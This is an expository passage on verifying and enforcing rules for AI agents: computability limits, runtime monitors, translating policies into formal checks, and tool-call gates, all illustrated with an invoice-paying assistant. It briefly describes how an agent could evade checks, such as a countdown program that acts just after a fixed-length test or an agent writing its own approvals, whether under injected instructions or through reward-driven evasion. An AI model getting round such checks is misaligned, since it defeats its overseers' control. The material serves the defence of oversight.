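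The same method works for almost any rule about behaviour. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide a property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. A version of the argument in Pérez-Acle also covers visible actions such as payments. If a rule permits some programs and forbids others, it must either permit or forbid a program that runs forever without doing anything visible. We can choose a program *q* that the rule treats the opposite way, then write a program that runs *C* silently and behaves like *q* if *C* stops. The rule treats this new program like *q* only if *C* stops, so anyone who could tell whether the program is permitted would know whether *C* stops.

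Rice's theorem applies only to a program's behaviour. It is easy to check whether the code is shorter than a page, because length is a property of the text.

The theorem also leaves open whether the problem lies in certifying violations, compliance, or both. Pérez-Acle gives a general condition: certificates can cover a whole category of programs exactly when some finite record of visible events permanently establishes each member's place in it, and a machine can list the records that do so. A record that contains a forbidden payment establishes a violation, because nothing the program does later removes the payment, but no finite record establishes that a program never makes one. The condition closely parallels Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety properties for single runs, and it suggests a way to write rules that are easier to certify. For instance, a program can visibly meet the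 requirement "Publish a signed statement before acting" on a given input, and later behaviour can't undo that.

### Safe programs without certificates

A sound certificate system misses infinitely many safe programs. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add them to the list by hand and make the system complete, which the halting argument rules out.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that the system cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A standard theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code. If a certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, and the system would have certified an unsafe program. A sound system therefore has no such certificate, so the search never ends and the program never opens the safe. One could add this argument to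 the system as a new kind of certificate, but there would then be another safe program that the enlarged system could not certify.

The missing program is about as long as the code of the checker that fails to certify it, plus a fixed amount. In a test with four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, the fixed amount was about 940 characters. No checker certified the program built against it, and none of those programs opened the safe within 100,000 steps.

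A different argument for the limits of verification uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes an agent's input, its output and the policy as a single string *x*. *P*(*x*) means that the output complies with the policy, and *K*(*x*) is the complexity of *x*. The theorem is that a sound system of proofs cannot, once *n* is large enough, prove any statement of the form

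*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*.

Suppose it could. Then a program could go through all the proofs in order, stop at the first one of this form, and print its *x*. That program would consist of a fixed part and roughly log *n* bits to specify *n*, so for large *n* it would be shorter than *n* bits. But then *K*(*x*) would be less than *n*, so the system would have proved something false.

For some policies, a fixed verifier can certify every compliant case, however complex. For example, half of all strings comply with the policy "*x* begins with 0", and a checker can certify each of them by reading a single bit. This policy satisfies Hasan's assumption that compliant cases are plentiful, so it doesn't follow that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity, as Hasan concludes. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the claim *K*(*x*) > *n* is unprovable for large *n*, but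 a verifier doesn't need to prove that claim to certify compliance. Similarly, a program can compare the amount in a payment record with the cap even if the record contains megabytes of random data.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each case. This would save the verifier a lot of work but wouldn't extend what the system can prove, since a verifier with unlimited time could find the same proof by searching. The limit in Pérez-Acle is more serious because compliance itself has no certificate there.

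### Time limits and conservative lists

These impossibility results assume that a program can run forever. If the system stops every program after *T* steps, the gatekeeper only has to check whether the forbidden action occurs within those steps. It can do this by running the program in a sandbox, where actions have no outside effect. The limit has to apply to the real run as well as the test, or the program could wait until the test is over and then act. Ethereum, a blockchain that executes small programs, limits the computation in every transaction.

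A gatekeeper that reads the code instead of running it can't always save time and still be right. For any checker, Pérez-Acle builds a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well within the time limit of *T* steps, the program has time to prove it wrong. A checker that never makes mistakes must therefore take about *T* steps on this program, up to a constant factor, which is no better than the sandbox.

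In a simulation of this contest, each of eight checkers was tested on programs designed to make it fail, with step limits from 8 to 1,024. The checker that ran each program for the full limit was always right, and the other seven were always wrong, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

In theory, a long enough run can show that a program with finite memory will never act. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states, so if it has run for that many steps without acting, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same steps forever. This is useless in practice, because with only 300 bits, 2^*m* is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more steps than any computer could run.

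A better solution is to stop trying to judge every program. Let *P* be the set of safe programs and *O* the set of programs that the company actually needs. The gatekeeper can work from any list *A* with

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*,

meaning that *A* contains everything the company needs and nothing unsafe. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet both demands exactly when such an *A* exists and a program can decide what belongs to it.

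The invoice assistant's employer could accept only programs that fill in a fixed template with a supplier, an amount and an invoice number. If engineers have proved that programs built from the template never make payments after revocation, the gatekeeper only needs to check that a program's text matches the template, which is simple. It will also reject many safe programs, but the company did not want those. The Linux kernel similarly admits only extension programs that its verifier can prove safe.

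Conservative lists also work for duties. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a gatekeeper that must accept only programs that eventually stop. It can accept only those that stop within 100 steps, but it will then reject slower programs that also stop.

A crude list can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tried the rule "accept only programs with no forbidden action anywhere" on all possible machines of a simple type. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. With a similar list for confidentiality, which accepted only machines that publish nothing, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. If the company needs every safe program, so that *O* = *P*, no list can meet that requirement.

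### How often the hard cases arise

An engineer could reasonably object that nobody writes programs like the ones in these proofs for ordinary work, such as one that opens a safe if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Pérez-Acle's own simulations support the objection. The largest used 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. With 16 steps it missed 2.9%, and with 32 steps it missed 0.2%. With 64 steps it missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and with 128 or more it missed none.

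For confidentiality, by contrast, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, no matter how long it ran. In every wrong rejection at the longest setting, 4,096 steps, the two runs were publishing the same endless sequence at different speeds. One run was ahead whenever the test stopped, so the outputs looked different.

These results don't justify a 128-step test for real agents, because useful programs often wait before they act and random strings of instructions seldom do. A program that pays a supplier on the last day of the month may run for millions of steps first. The error counts also leave out programs whose status Pérez-Acle's methods could not settle, and late violations may be more common among those.

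The objection is even weaker if whoever writes the program wants it to pass. A simple countdown can outlast a test of fixed length, so the program doesn't need to involve an unsolved problem in mathematics. In Pérez-Acle's simplest example, a program that counts down from *d* performs the forbidden action at step 2*d* + 3, so a countdown from 63 passes a 128-step test and performs the action at step 129. An agent could produce such a program because an attacker has planted instructions in an invoice, or because training has rewarded it for getting past checks.

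The theorems rule out a checker that is fast, always gives an answer and is always right. They give little information about how often a good checker will fail on honest code, and existing tools may do very well there. A company can choose which of these three properties to give up. For irreversible actions, it should usually allow the checker to return no answer and treat that result as a rejection.

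### Blocking actions during the run

A gate's task is easier than a gatekeeper's, because a gate only has to decide about the next action. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes monitors that follow a program as it runs and stop it just before it breaks a rule. For example, a monitor can enforce the rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state where everything is allowed. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to a second state, in which it stops the program if it tries to send. The same two-state design can enforce the rule that the invoice assistant must not make payments after revocation.

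The monitor enforces a "never" that no gatekeeper can always certify. Hamlen and colleagues explain why this is consistent with the halting argument. The rules that a gatekeeper can enforce exactly by reading programs are the decidable ones. A monitor can also enforce some undecidable rules, because it waits until the forbidden event is about to happen. If a program is written to solve a puzzle and then make a forbidden payment, the monitor lets it work on the puzzle indefinitely and blocks the payment if the program attempts it, so the monitor doesn't need to determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

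The gatekeeper checks before the program runs whether it would behave well without intervention. The monitor intervenes during the run, and any program it stops was already unsafe. The monitor may also detect the problem late. If the assistant is splitting one invoice into three payments and the third would exceed the cap, the monitor blocks it after the first two have gone out, and someone has to sort out the result. A gatekeeper would have rejected the program before any money moved.

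Schneider proved that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties. Ray extends the result to gates for AI agents, whose actions may be irreversible and contain unlimited data, such as names and amounts. The gate must be sound. It must also be *transparent*, meaning that it changes nothing if everything the agent proposes complies with the rule.

A *good prefix* is a finite history that has not yet broken the rule beyond repair. Ray's theorem is that a gate can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise its good prefixes. (The rule must also allow at least one course of action.)

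If the gate can recognise a safety property's good prefixes, it can enforce the property by blocking any action after which the history would no longer be good. Conversely, if a rule is not a safety property, some infinite run breaks it even though every finite prefix of that run could still have led to a compliant one. If an agent proposes the actions of this run one at a time, the gate can never block one, because the history with that action added is still the start of a compliant run, and transparency requires the gate to leave compliant runs unchanged. The gate therefore allows the entire run, and the rule is broken.

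The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to any question it can't compute, such as whether an email contains personal data, but a fallible judge can't guarantee this.

### Payments, confirmations and deadlines

Ray's example of an unenforceable rule is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate can't determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the rule is broken and the money has already been sent. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an assistant that would have confirmed. A more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, can hold the payment back until the confirmation arrives. This works only if the payment can wait, so it fails when the confirmation acknowledges money already received.

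A deadline turns the duty into a safety property, but it matters how the deadline is measured.

| Rule | Safety property? | Can a gate enforce it by blocking actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment is eventually confirmed | No | No |
| Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours | Yes | No |
| Every payment is confirmed within the assistant's next ten actions | Yes | Yes |

A gate can't enforce the 24-hour rule because time passes whatever the gate does. Schneider noticed this problem for rules that require access to a resource within a number of seconds. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), dealt with it by separating the events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A rule is enforceable only if every violation comes from an event that the monitor can prevent. They show that a monitor can enforce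 "allow no login for three time units after a failed attempt", because only a login breaks that rule, but not "deliver within three time units of a request", because the fourth tick breaks the rule if nothing has been delivered.

The daily cap on payments is enforceable for the same reason. A new day never causes a violation, so the gate needs a reliable clock but doesn't need to be able to stop it. Enforcing the 24-hour rule requires something more, such as a gate that can send the confirmation itself shortly before the deadline. Without that, a monitor can only report that the deadline was missed.

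If the deadline is ten actions, the gate counts the assistant's actions after a payment. Once the assistant has taken nine without confirming the payment, the gate blocks everything except the confirmation. But the assistant can still stop work altogether, in which case the tenth action never happens, the rule is not broken, and the payment stays unconfirmed. Schneider similarly points out that a monitor can stop a seller who has been paid from doing anything else before delivering, but can't make the seller deliver. An enforceable deadline therefore gives the company less than it wanted. If an unconfirmed payment would do real damage, the company also needs someone to notice when the assistant has stopped.

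A gate that checks only one run cannot enforce confidentiality, because detecting a leak requires comparing runs. Hamlen and colleagues describe another way to enforce it. Suppose a folder contains a file whose existence is secret. No monitor can enforce the rule that programs must behave as if the file did not exist, but the system can rewrite each program before it runs so that any request for the folder's contents returns a list without the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it, so nobody has to work out which programs would have leaked. For the invoice assistant, the equivalent is to deny it access to the bank balance, which is simpler than checking every email for traces of the balance.

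### Checking the rules themselves

A gate can perfectly enforce a badly written rule. For example, if someone types the cap into the wrong field, the rule may never block anything. A company would want to know this before relying on the gate. Ray examines whether a program can determine if a given rule could ever block an action.

If rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can decide for every rule whether it will ever block an action. Two such counters, known as a Minsky machine, can simulate any computation. One can therefore write a rule that blocks an action exactly when a chosen computation halts, so deciding whether the rule ever blocks an action would mean solving the halting problem. The gate can still enforce this rule by updating the counters after each action and checking the result.

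Ray also identifies a more limited language in which the question is decidable. Counters can only increase, and a rule can compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter. A rule about individual recipients can refer only to the recipient of the current payment. These limits make the number of cases finite. If the cap is $10,000 and amounts are in whole dollars, the checker needs one case for each total from $0 to $10,000 and a single case for all higher totals, because a total above the cap never comes back down. It needs to consider only one recipient, because the same rule applies to each recipient independently.

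The problem is then in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, although the time may grow exponentially with the size of the rules. The language can express both of the invoice assistant's safety rules, the daily cap and the ban on payments after revocation. It can't express a rule that lets refunds lower a recipient's total, so a company that wants such a rule may lose the guarantee that a program can check its rules for mistakes of this kind.

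## Policy compliance: turning written rules into machine checks

A gate can apply a rule only after someone has put it into a formal language, but companies write most of their policies in ordinary prose. Translating a policy is much like translating a theorem into Lean, except that policies also refer to facts about the world, such as who counts as a manager. The translator has to decide both what each word means and where each fact will come from.

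### One rule in Datalog

Suppose the invoice assistant's policy includes the rule "Any single payment above $5,000 requires a manager's prior approval." To turn the rule into a check, an engineer first splits it into *predicates*, conditions that are each true or false of a given case, and then matches each predicate to a fact that a system records.

| Words in the policy | Predicate | Source of the fact |
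|---|---|---|
| "single payment" | `Payment(a, invoice, amount)` | The tool call that the assistant proposes |
| "above $5,000" | `amount > 5000` | The amount in that call |
| "approval" | `Approval(person, invoice)` | The log of the approval system |
| "a manager's" | `Manager(person)` | The staff directory |
| "prior" | None needed | The gate applies the rule before the payment leaves |

The next step is to write the formal rule. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. Their system, FORGE, applies Datalog rules to each action that an agent proposes. In their style, the approval rule looks like this:

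```
Deny(a) :- Payment(a, invoice, amount), amount > 5000, not Approved(invoice).
Approved(invoice) :- Approval(person, invoice), Manager(person).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". Suppose the assistant proposes payment `p7`, and the company's systems supply three facts:

```
Payment(p7, inv118, 7200).
Approval(dana, inv118).
Manager(dana).
```

The last two facts imply `Approved(inv118)`, so `Deny(p7)` does not follow and the rule lets the payment through. If the staff directory did not list Dana as a manager, the engine could not derive the approval. Datalog treats whatever it can't derive as false, so the rule would block the payment. This default is cautious for approvals but risky for a rule such as "Block payments to suppliers under investigation", because the payment would go through if a supplier under investigation were missing from the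 list.

Datalog rules can also refer to themselves, which is useful for chains of authority. If managers may delegate approval, and the people they choose may delegate it further, two rules cover chains of any length:

```
CanApprove(p) :- Manager(p).
CanApprove(p) :- Delegated(q, p), CanApprove(q).
```

Evaluation on a finite set of facts always ends with a single result, as long as no predicate depends on its own negation. This makes the language suitable for a gate, which needs an answer before each payment.

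FORGE's guarantee assumes that the facts it's given accurately describe what happened, so the approval should be an *attested field*, a fact recorded by infrastructure that the agent can't alter. If the assistant could add entries to the approval log, it could approve its own payments.

In the last step, a tester works out from the policy what should happen in each case, then runs the rule to check whether the results match.

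| Case | Verdict from the text | Verdict from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $5,000, no approval | Allow | Allow |
| $7,200, approved by a clerk | Block | Block |
| $7,200, approval for a different invoice | Block | Block |
| Approved at $7,200, then reissued by the supplier at $9,000 | Unclear | Allow |
| An $8,000 invoice paid as two payments of $4,000, no approval | Allow | Allow |

With the reissued invoice, the problem is that the engineer attached the approval to an invoice without noticing that this was a choice. The manager may have meant to approve an amount. Adding the amount to `Approval` would fix this, but would also block a payment that differs by a cent because of rounding. The split payment is a problem with the policy itself. The rule follows the text correctly, but the text lets the assistant avoid a control the company presumably wanted.

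### How many rules a machine could check

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the rules that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents in instruction files, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Its snapshot of May 23, 2026 contains 84 files and 2,116 statements. Of the statements, 1,361 are policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on an action, and the rest describe the project. The paper sorts the policies by what a check would have to examine.

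| What a check has to examine | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| A single event, such as one command | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Several events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

Zheng and colleagues call the last three groups, 83% of the policies, *system-observable*. Only 26.4% of these 1,127 policies, or about 22% of all the policies, specify every command, path and pattern that a check would need. Checking another 64.2% requires knowledge of the project. For example, "the full test suite" does not identify the command that runs the tests. The remaining 9.4% depend on the current task, as in "Do not update dependencies without approval", where the user may give approval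 during the session.

Rules about several events are the least complete. About 95% of them need outside context, compared with 58% of rules about file contents. To enforce "Run the full test suite before committing", for example, an engineer has to track what the agent has done and find out what the project's tests are.

ActPlane, the system the study was meant to motivate, leaves much of this work to the agent, which has already read the project and can replace "the full test suite" with an actual command. Because this lets the agent write some of its own restrictions, Zheng and colleagues separate the rules by when they load. The agent can't weaken any rule loaded before it starts, but the rules it writes later help only if it is trying to comply.

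The 83% figure probably overestimates the share of rules that can be checked procedurally. "Update docs when behavior changes" counts as a rule about several events, and a program can detect which files changed, but someone still has to judge whether the software's behaviour changed. The labels also came from language models, and people reviewed a sample of 100 statements.

These percentages don't carry over to law or customer service. Coding agents work through files and commands, which leave records, and developers write instruction files specifically for agents. In customer service, much of the evidence is in conversation. Palumbo and colleagues translated two policies from a customer-service benchmark, one for retail and one for an airline. The retail rules rely on system records, such as the original payment method for an order, but some of the airline rules depend on the reason a passenger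 gives for cancelling, so something has to interpret the passenger's words before the rule can run. Legal rules often depend on judgments that logs don't contain, such as whether an action was "reasonable", and the study of coding projects has no data on rules of that kind.

Checking instructions for AI probably depends on context, as checking contracts does. To check whether a payment was made within five business days, a program needs a calendar of holidays. To check whether an AI ran "the full test suite", it needs to know which command runs that suite.

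### Automating the translation

A language model can translate a whole policy into machine checks in minutes, so most of the effort goes into finding its mistakes. Three recent systems check the translations in different ways, but their main results measure how agents behave under the rules, which is only indirect evidence that the translations are right.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate policies into Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for access rules. One model writes the rules, and two critics review them. The "hard" critic is ordinary software that checks for syntax errors, references to things that don't exist, contradictions and rules that can never have an effect. The "soft" critic is a language model that judges whether the rules match the original text. The first model then revises the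 rules in response to both critics.

Mondl and colleagues tested this approach on an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Another team had written the policy with GPT-5.2's help and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through their Cedar rules, including extra rules that a model had copied from the other team's software. When the agent tried to change a record, the rules blocked every run with a manipulative prompt and 94% to 100% of runs on ordinary tasks, depending on the agent's set-up.

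The high block rates can't show whether the translation is accurate or just too strict, because a rule set that banned all changes would have blocked 100% of these runs. Mondl and colleagues take the rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones. They may be right, since the two rules that blocked the most actions required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change, and the recorded agents may well have skipped both steps.

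Cedar also evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. To enforce the approval rule in Cedar, the company would need another program to look up the approval and attach it to the payment request.

Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that translation by a language model "carries no formal guarantee", and describe three ways it can fail. For the invoice policy, the model could leave out the condition that the approver is a manager, invent a ban on new suppliers, or write "at least $5,000" instead of "above $5,000". They recommend checking for *coverage*, which means that at least one rule represents each requirement in the text, and *faithfulness*, which they use in a narrower sense than usual to mean that the text justifies each rule.

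Each check misses some errors by itself. Coverage only looks for omissions, so the invented ban on new suppliers would pass, and a rule that accepts anyone's approval might pass because it does deal with approvals. Comparing each rule with the text should catch both errors, but whoever makes the comparison has to interpret the policy and can misread it too. Agents completed more of the airline and retail tasks with the translated policies enforced, which suggests that the rules did not block much legitimate work but is weaker evidence that no rule was missing.

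*interwhen* reduces how much a person has to read. A language model first writes a formal specification of the policy in Lean. It then writes the *verifiers*, the programs that check the agent's actions, and proofs that each verifier accepts exactly what the specification allows. Lean checks the proofs, so a person needs to compare only the specification with the policy. If the specification has "at least $5,000" where the policy has "above $5,000", Lean will accept a verifier with the same mistake.

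The paper tests generated verifiers on customer-service tasks for a telecom company. A task counts as a success only if the agent reaches the right result and takes the right actions. The agent used a version of Qwen3.

| Verifiers | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Based on the policy | 42.1% |
| Based on the policy and on errors in earlier runs | 71.1% |
| The same, plus checks based on the user's request | 87.7% |

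People had validated the Python verifiers used for the 87.7% score. Automatically generated Lean verifiers with proofs reached 83.8%, so removing most of the manual review lowered the score by about four percentage points. The difference doesn't measure translation errors, because an agent can fail a task for other reasons, and some mistranslated rules never affect the result.

The table also shows that most of the improvement came from rules that were not in the policy. For example, the policy allowed a data refill of "at most 2GB", but the benchmark required exactly 2GB, so a perfect translation of the policy would have let the agent add 1GB and fail. The developers found such gaps by reading failed runs. A company could do the same, but rules based on a benchmark's failures may work better on that benchmark than with new customers.

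AWS sells a related service, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a model's answers against a formal version of an uploaded document. A language model turns the document into variables and if-then rules. AWS's *prove it part 2* warns that the model may misinterpret variables with vague descriptions. For instance, it might use a variable called `approved` for approval of either the supplier or the payment.

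The service now links policies to the source document to help reviewers, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). In the same announcement, AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. This figure measures the accuracy of verdicts on a model's answers, not the chance that a rule matches its source.

The service can also generate test questions from the document, as AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) describes. This saves work, but a model that misreads a sentence when writing the rule may misread it the same way when writing the test. Tests from someone who applies the policy every day would be more independent.

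### What a solver can prove before the rules take effect

Once the rules are formal, a solver can check them for faults before the agent starts work. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the formula describes a fault, any values the solver finds are an example of that fault. If it proves that no such values exist, the rules are free of that fault for every possible request, including those nobody thought to test.

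| Question | What the solver looks for | What it means if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Do two rules conflict? | A request that one rule allows and the other forbids | The rules never conflict |
| Can anyone use this permission? | A request that the permission covers and no ban blocks | The permission is unreachable |
| Does a change widen access? | A request that the new rules allow and the old rules block | The change allows nothing new |

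Suppose the finance department wants to exempt long-standing suppliers from the approval rule. If *O*(*x*) means that the old rules allow request *x*, and *N*(*x*) means that the new ones do, the solver looks for an *x* such that

*N*(*x*) and not *O*(*x*).

The solver might return the example of a $6,000 payment to a long-standing supplier without approval. Here the wider access is deliberate, but the solver would also return an example if someone had widened it by accident. The department then has to decide whether to allow that payment.

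An unreachable permission can reveal a mistake in either of two rules. Suppose the company adds "Payments between $10,001 and $20,000 are allowed with a director's approval". The daily cap of $10,000 per recipient already blocks all of these payments, so the solver will report that nobody can use the permission. It can't determine whether the company should add an exception to the cap or drop the new rule.

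Systems handle conflicting rules differently. FORGE blocks an action if any rule denies it, even if another rule allows it. This is cautious, but an accidental ban may go unnoticed until it holds up a legitimate payment. According to AWS, Automated Reasoning checks return `IMPOSSIBLE` for every request when rules conflict, which is inconvenient but makes the problem hard to miss.

Solvers are also good at finding permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in a sandbox, has a prover built on the solver Z3. The prover looks for routes by which data could leave the sandbox, ways around write restrictions, and chains of programs that would give an agent more power than any single program would. If the invoice assistant is allowed to read the supplier database and run a program that can contact outside servers, it could send the database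 to a stranger, even though neither permission explicitly allows sending data out.

*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes AWS Greenlight, a service in preview as of December 2026 that applies similar analysis to company policies. A language model drafts rules from materials such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicts and any way for the agent to reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Greenlight denies access to any tool the team has not approved, so forgetting to grant a permission stops the agent from working but does not expose the tool.

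In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson explains that the solver considers every order in which an agent could call its tools, and that rules can depend on what has already happened in the task. Dickson also lists assumptions from AWS's documentation. The analysis assumes that tools report accurately, so it doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule applies only to the exact spelling it uses, so a ban on payments to "Acme Ltd" would miss "Acme Limited". The access check covers only the gateway the user names, though the agent might be able to reach another. The analysis also leaves some questions unanswered.

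The language of the rules can also prevent a check from giving an answer. Palumbo and colleagues note that analysis before deployment is not always complete for Datalog policies with unrestricted recursion. FORGE can still apply such a policy to each action because it works from a finite set of facts at that point. Ray found the same trade-off for counters, where richer rules remain enforceable but become harder to check in advance.

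### Whether the rule is what the author meant

Suppose an engineer types $50,000 instead of $5,000 in the approval rule. The daily cap already blocks every payment that the mistyped rule would block, so the rule has no effect, and a solver can detect that. If the engineer types $8,000, the rule has an effect and conflicts with nothing. Comparing it with an earlier version would reveal the wider access, but a first draft has no earlier version. The rule would pass every check in the table above, and the assistant could pay $7,200 without approval.

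*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, argues that developers should pair policy generation with formal verification, so that the policy "provably enforces the intended constraints". It also acknowledges that verifying whether a policy captures those constraints is an open research problem. Part of this problem will remain however good the tools become, because a proof relates one formal statement to another, and the policy author's intention is not a formal statement. If someone writes the intention down formally to make a proof possible, they still need to know whether the formal version matches what was intended.

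Better proof tools therefore make the specification more important. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a company that verifies software, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Mistakes in policies may be harder to notice than mistakes in theorems, which are sometimes found when nobody can prove the theorem. A carelessly written payment rule runs without errors, and the company may not notice the mistake until it loses money.

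One response is to ask a question that people can answer more reliably. *Stratified abstraction of access control policies*, a paper on AWS's tools for analysing access rules, replaces "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". To answer the first question, a tool would need a definition of "correct" for each customer. It can compute who has access without one, and the customer can then compare the result with what they want. For the invoice assistant, a manager who can't read Datalog could look at a list of the largest payments that the rules allow without approval. An entry for $7,999 would show that the limit was mistyped.

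A company could also have two people or models translate the policy separately and use a solver to find a request on which the two versions disagree. Each disagreement points to an error or an ambiguity, such as whether an approval covers a reissued invoice. Agreement is weaker evidence that the translations are correct, because both translators may have made the same natural mistake.

Replaying old cases, as Greenlight does, can reveal rules that would have blocked normal work. It is less useful for finding rules that are too loose, since the worst payment a rule allows may be one nobody has attempted yet.

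All of these methods work better when the people who know the policy take part. Dickson points out that many companies keep their rules in folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, and in unrecorded exceptions. For example, an accounts clerk may have always paid the electricity bill without waiting for approval, because a late payment would shut down the factory. If the clerk never wrote that down, a check that follows the written policy exactly will block the payment.

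## Enforcing rules while the agent runs

Once a rule is written in a formal language, a gate can apply it to every action the agent proposes. How much this achieves depends on what the gate can inspect. Some gates inspect only the proposed call, some also inspect earlier calls, and some monitor what happens inside the programs the agent runs.

### One payment through a gate

Suppose the invoice assistant has read invoice 118, which is for $7,200, and proposes to pay it. The call goes to the gate before it goes to the bank:

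```
pay(invoice="inv118", amount=7200)
```

The gate stores a history of the run, which so far contains only the call that read the invoice. The approval rule applies because the amount is above $5,000, so the gate searches the history for a manager's approval of invoice 118. It finds none and blocks the call. The assistant receives this message instead of a reply from the bank: "Blocked: payments above $5,000 need a manager's prior approval. No approval found for inv118."

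The assistant then asks Dana, a manager, to approve the invoice, and Dana does. The approval system records the approval in the history, the assistant proposes the same payment again, and the gate allows it. The two calls are identical, so a check that read only the call would treat them the same way.

The wording of the message an agent receives when it breaks a rule strongly affects whether it then complies. Zheng and colleagues tested their system ActPlane on coding agents with and without explanations. It detected about three quarters of the violations either way. Agents then complied in 98% of the detected cases when they received an explanation, compared with 31% when they received only a generic refusal. But with explanations, ActPlane also disrupted more of the compliant runs, 18 out of 76 instead of 1, perhaps because agents obey mistaken explanations too.

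| Position of the gate | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At a single tool call | The proposed call and the current records | Earlier steps that left no record |
| Over the whole trace | All recorded calls, with their arguments and results | What a script does once it is running |
| In the operating system | Files, programs and network connections, including those a script uses | What the content means, and changes inside outside services |

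### Gates on single calls

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested simple gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the written policy forbids it. Without gates, 78% of failures by GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, left the database in the wrong state with no error from any tool.

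Each gate is a short Python function that reads the proposed call and the database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. It makes no model calls, so it costs very little to run. Four gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this test was not repeated. Gates can raise task success because an agent that makes a forbidden cancellation has usually failed the task as well.

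The next table covers these four gates and a fifth that the team tested but left out of the main set. A block counts as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the blocked call. The last column shows how the success rate changed when the team removed that row's gate from the set of five.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible reservations | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 points |
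| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 points |
| Follow the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 points |
| Basic economy (left out of the main set) | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 points |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 points |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain, because it is the only gate whose removal lowered success. But removing it lowered success by only 2 points, while the four gates together raised it by 12. Either the removal tests are noisy or the other gates partly compensate when it is removed. The table gives firmer evidence that a gate can be consistently wrong. The baggage gate blocked 40 changes that the reference solution makes, and because the gate is deterministic, it would block them every time.

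Gates are most useful when someone lies to the agent. In one task, the user gives a false time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The tested models handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. The gate reads the facts from the database, so the user's false claim does not affect it.

If one of these gates crashes, the software around it logs the error and lets the call through. The team chose this design, called *failing open*, so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate work. That is reasonable in a benchmark, where a wrong cancellation harms nobody. The invoice assistant's gate should block the call instead, because otherwise a crash while reading the approval log would let the payment through.

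### Rules about the order of actions

Some rules depend on earlier calls that may leave no mark in a database, such as "Confirm the customer's identity before looking up an order." Agent-C, a system from Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has a language for such rules. In simplified form, this one reads:

```
before(get_order_details(order), True,
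       find_user_id_by_email(email),
       output == owner(order))
```

The rule allows `get_order_details` only if an earlier call to `find_user_id_by_email` returned the order's owner. The `True` means the rule applies to every order.

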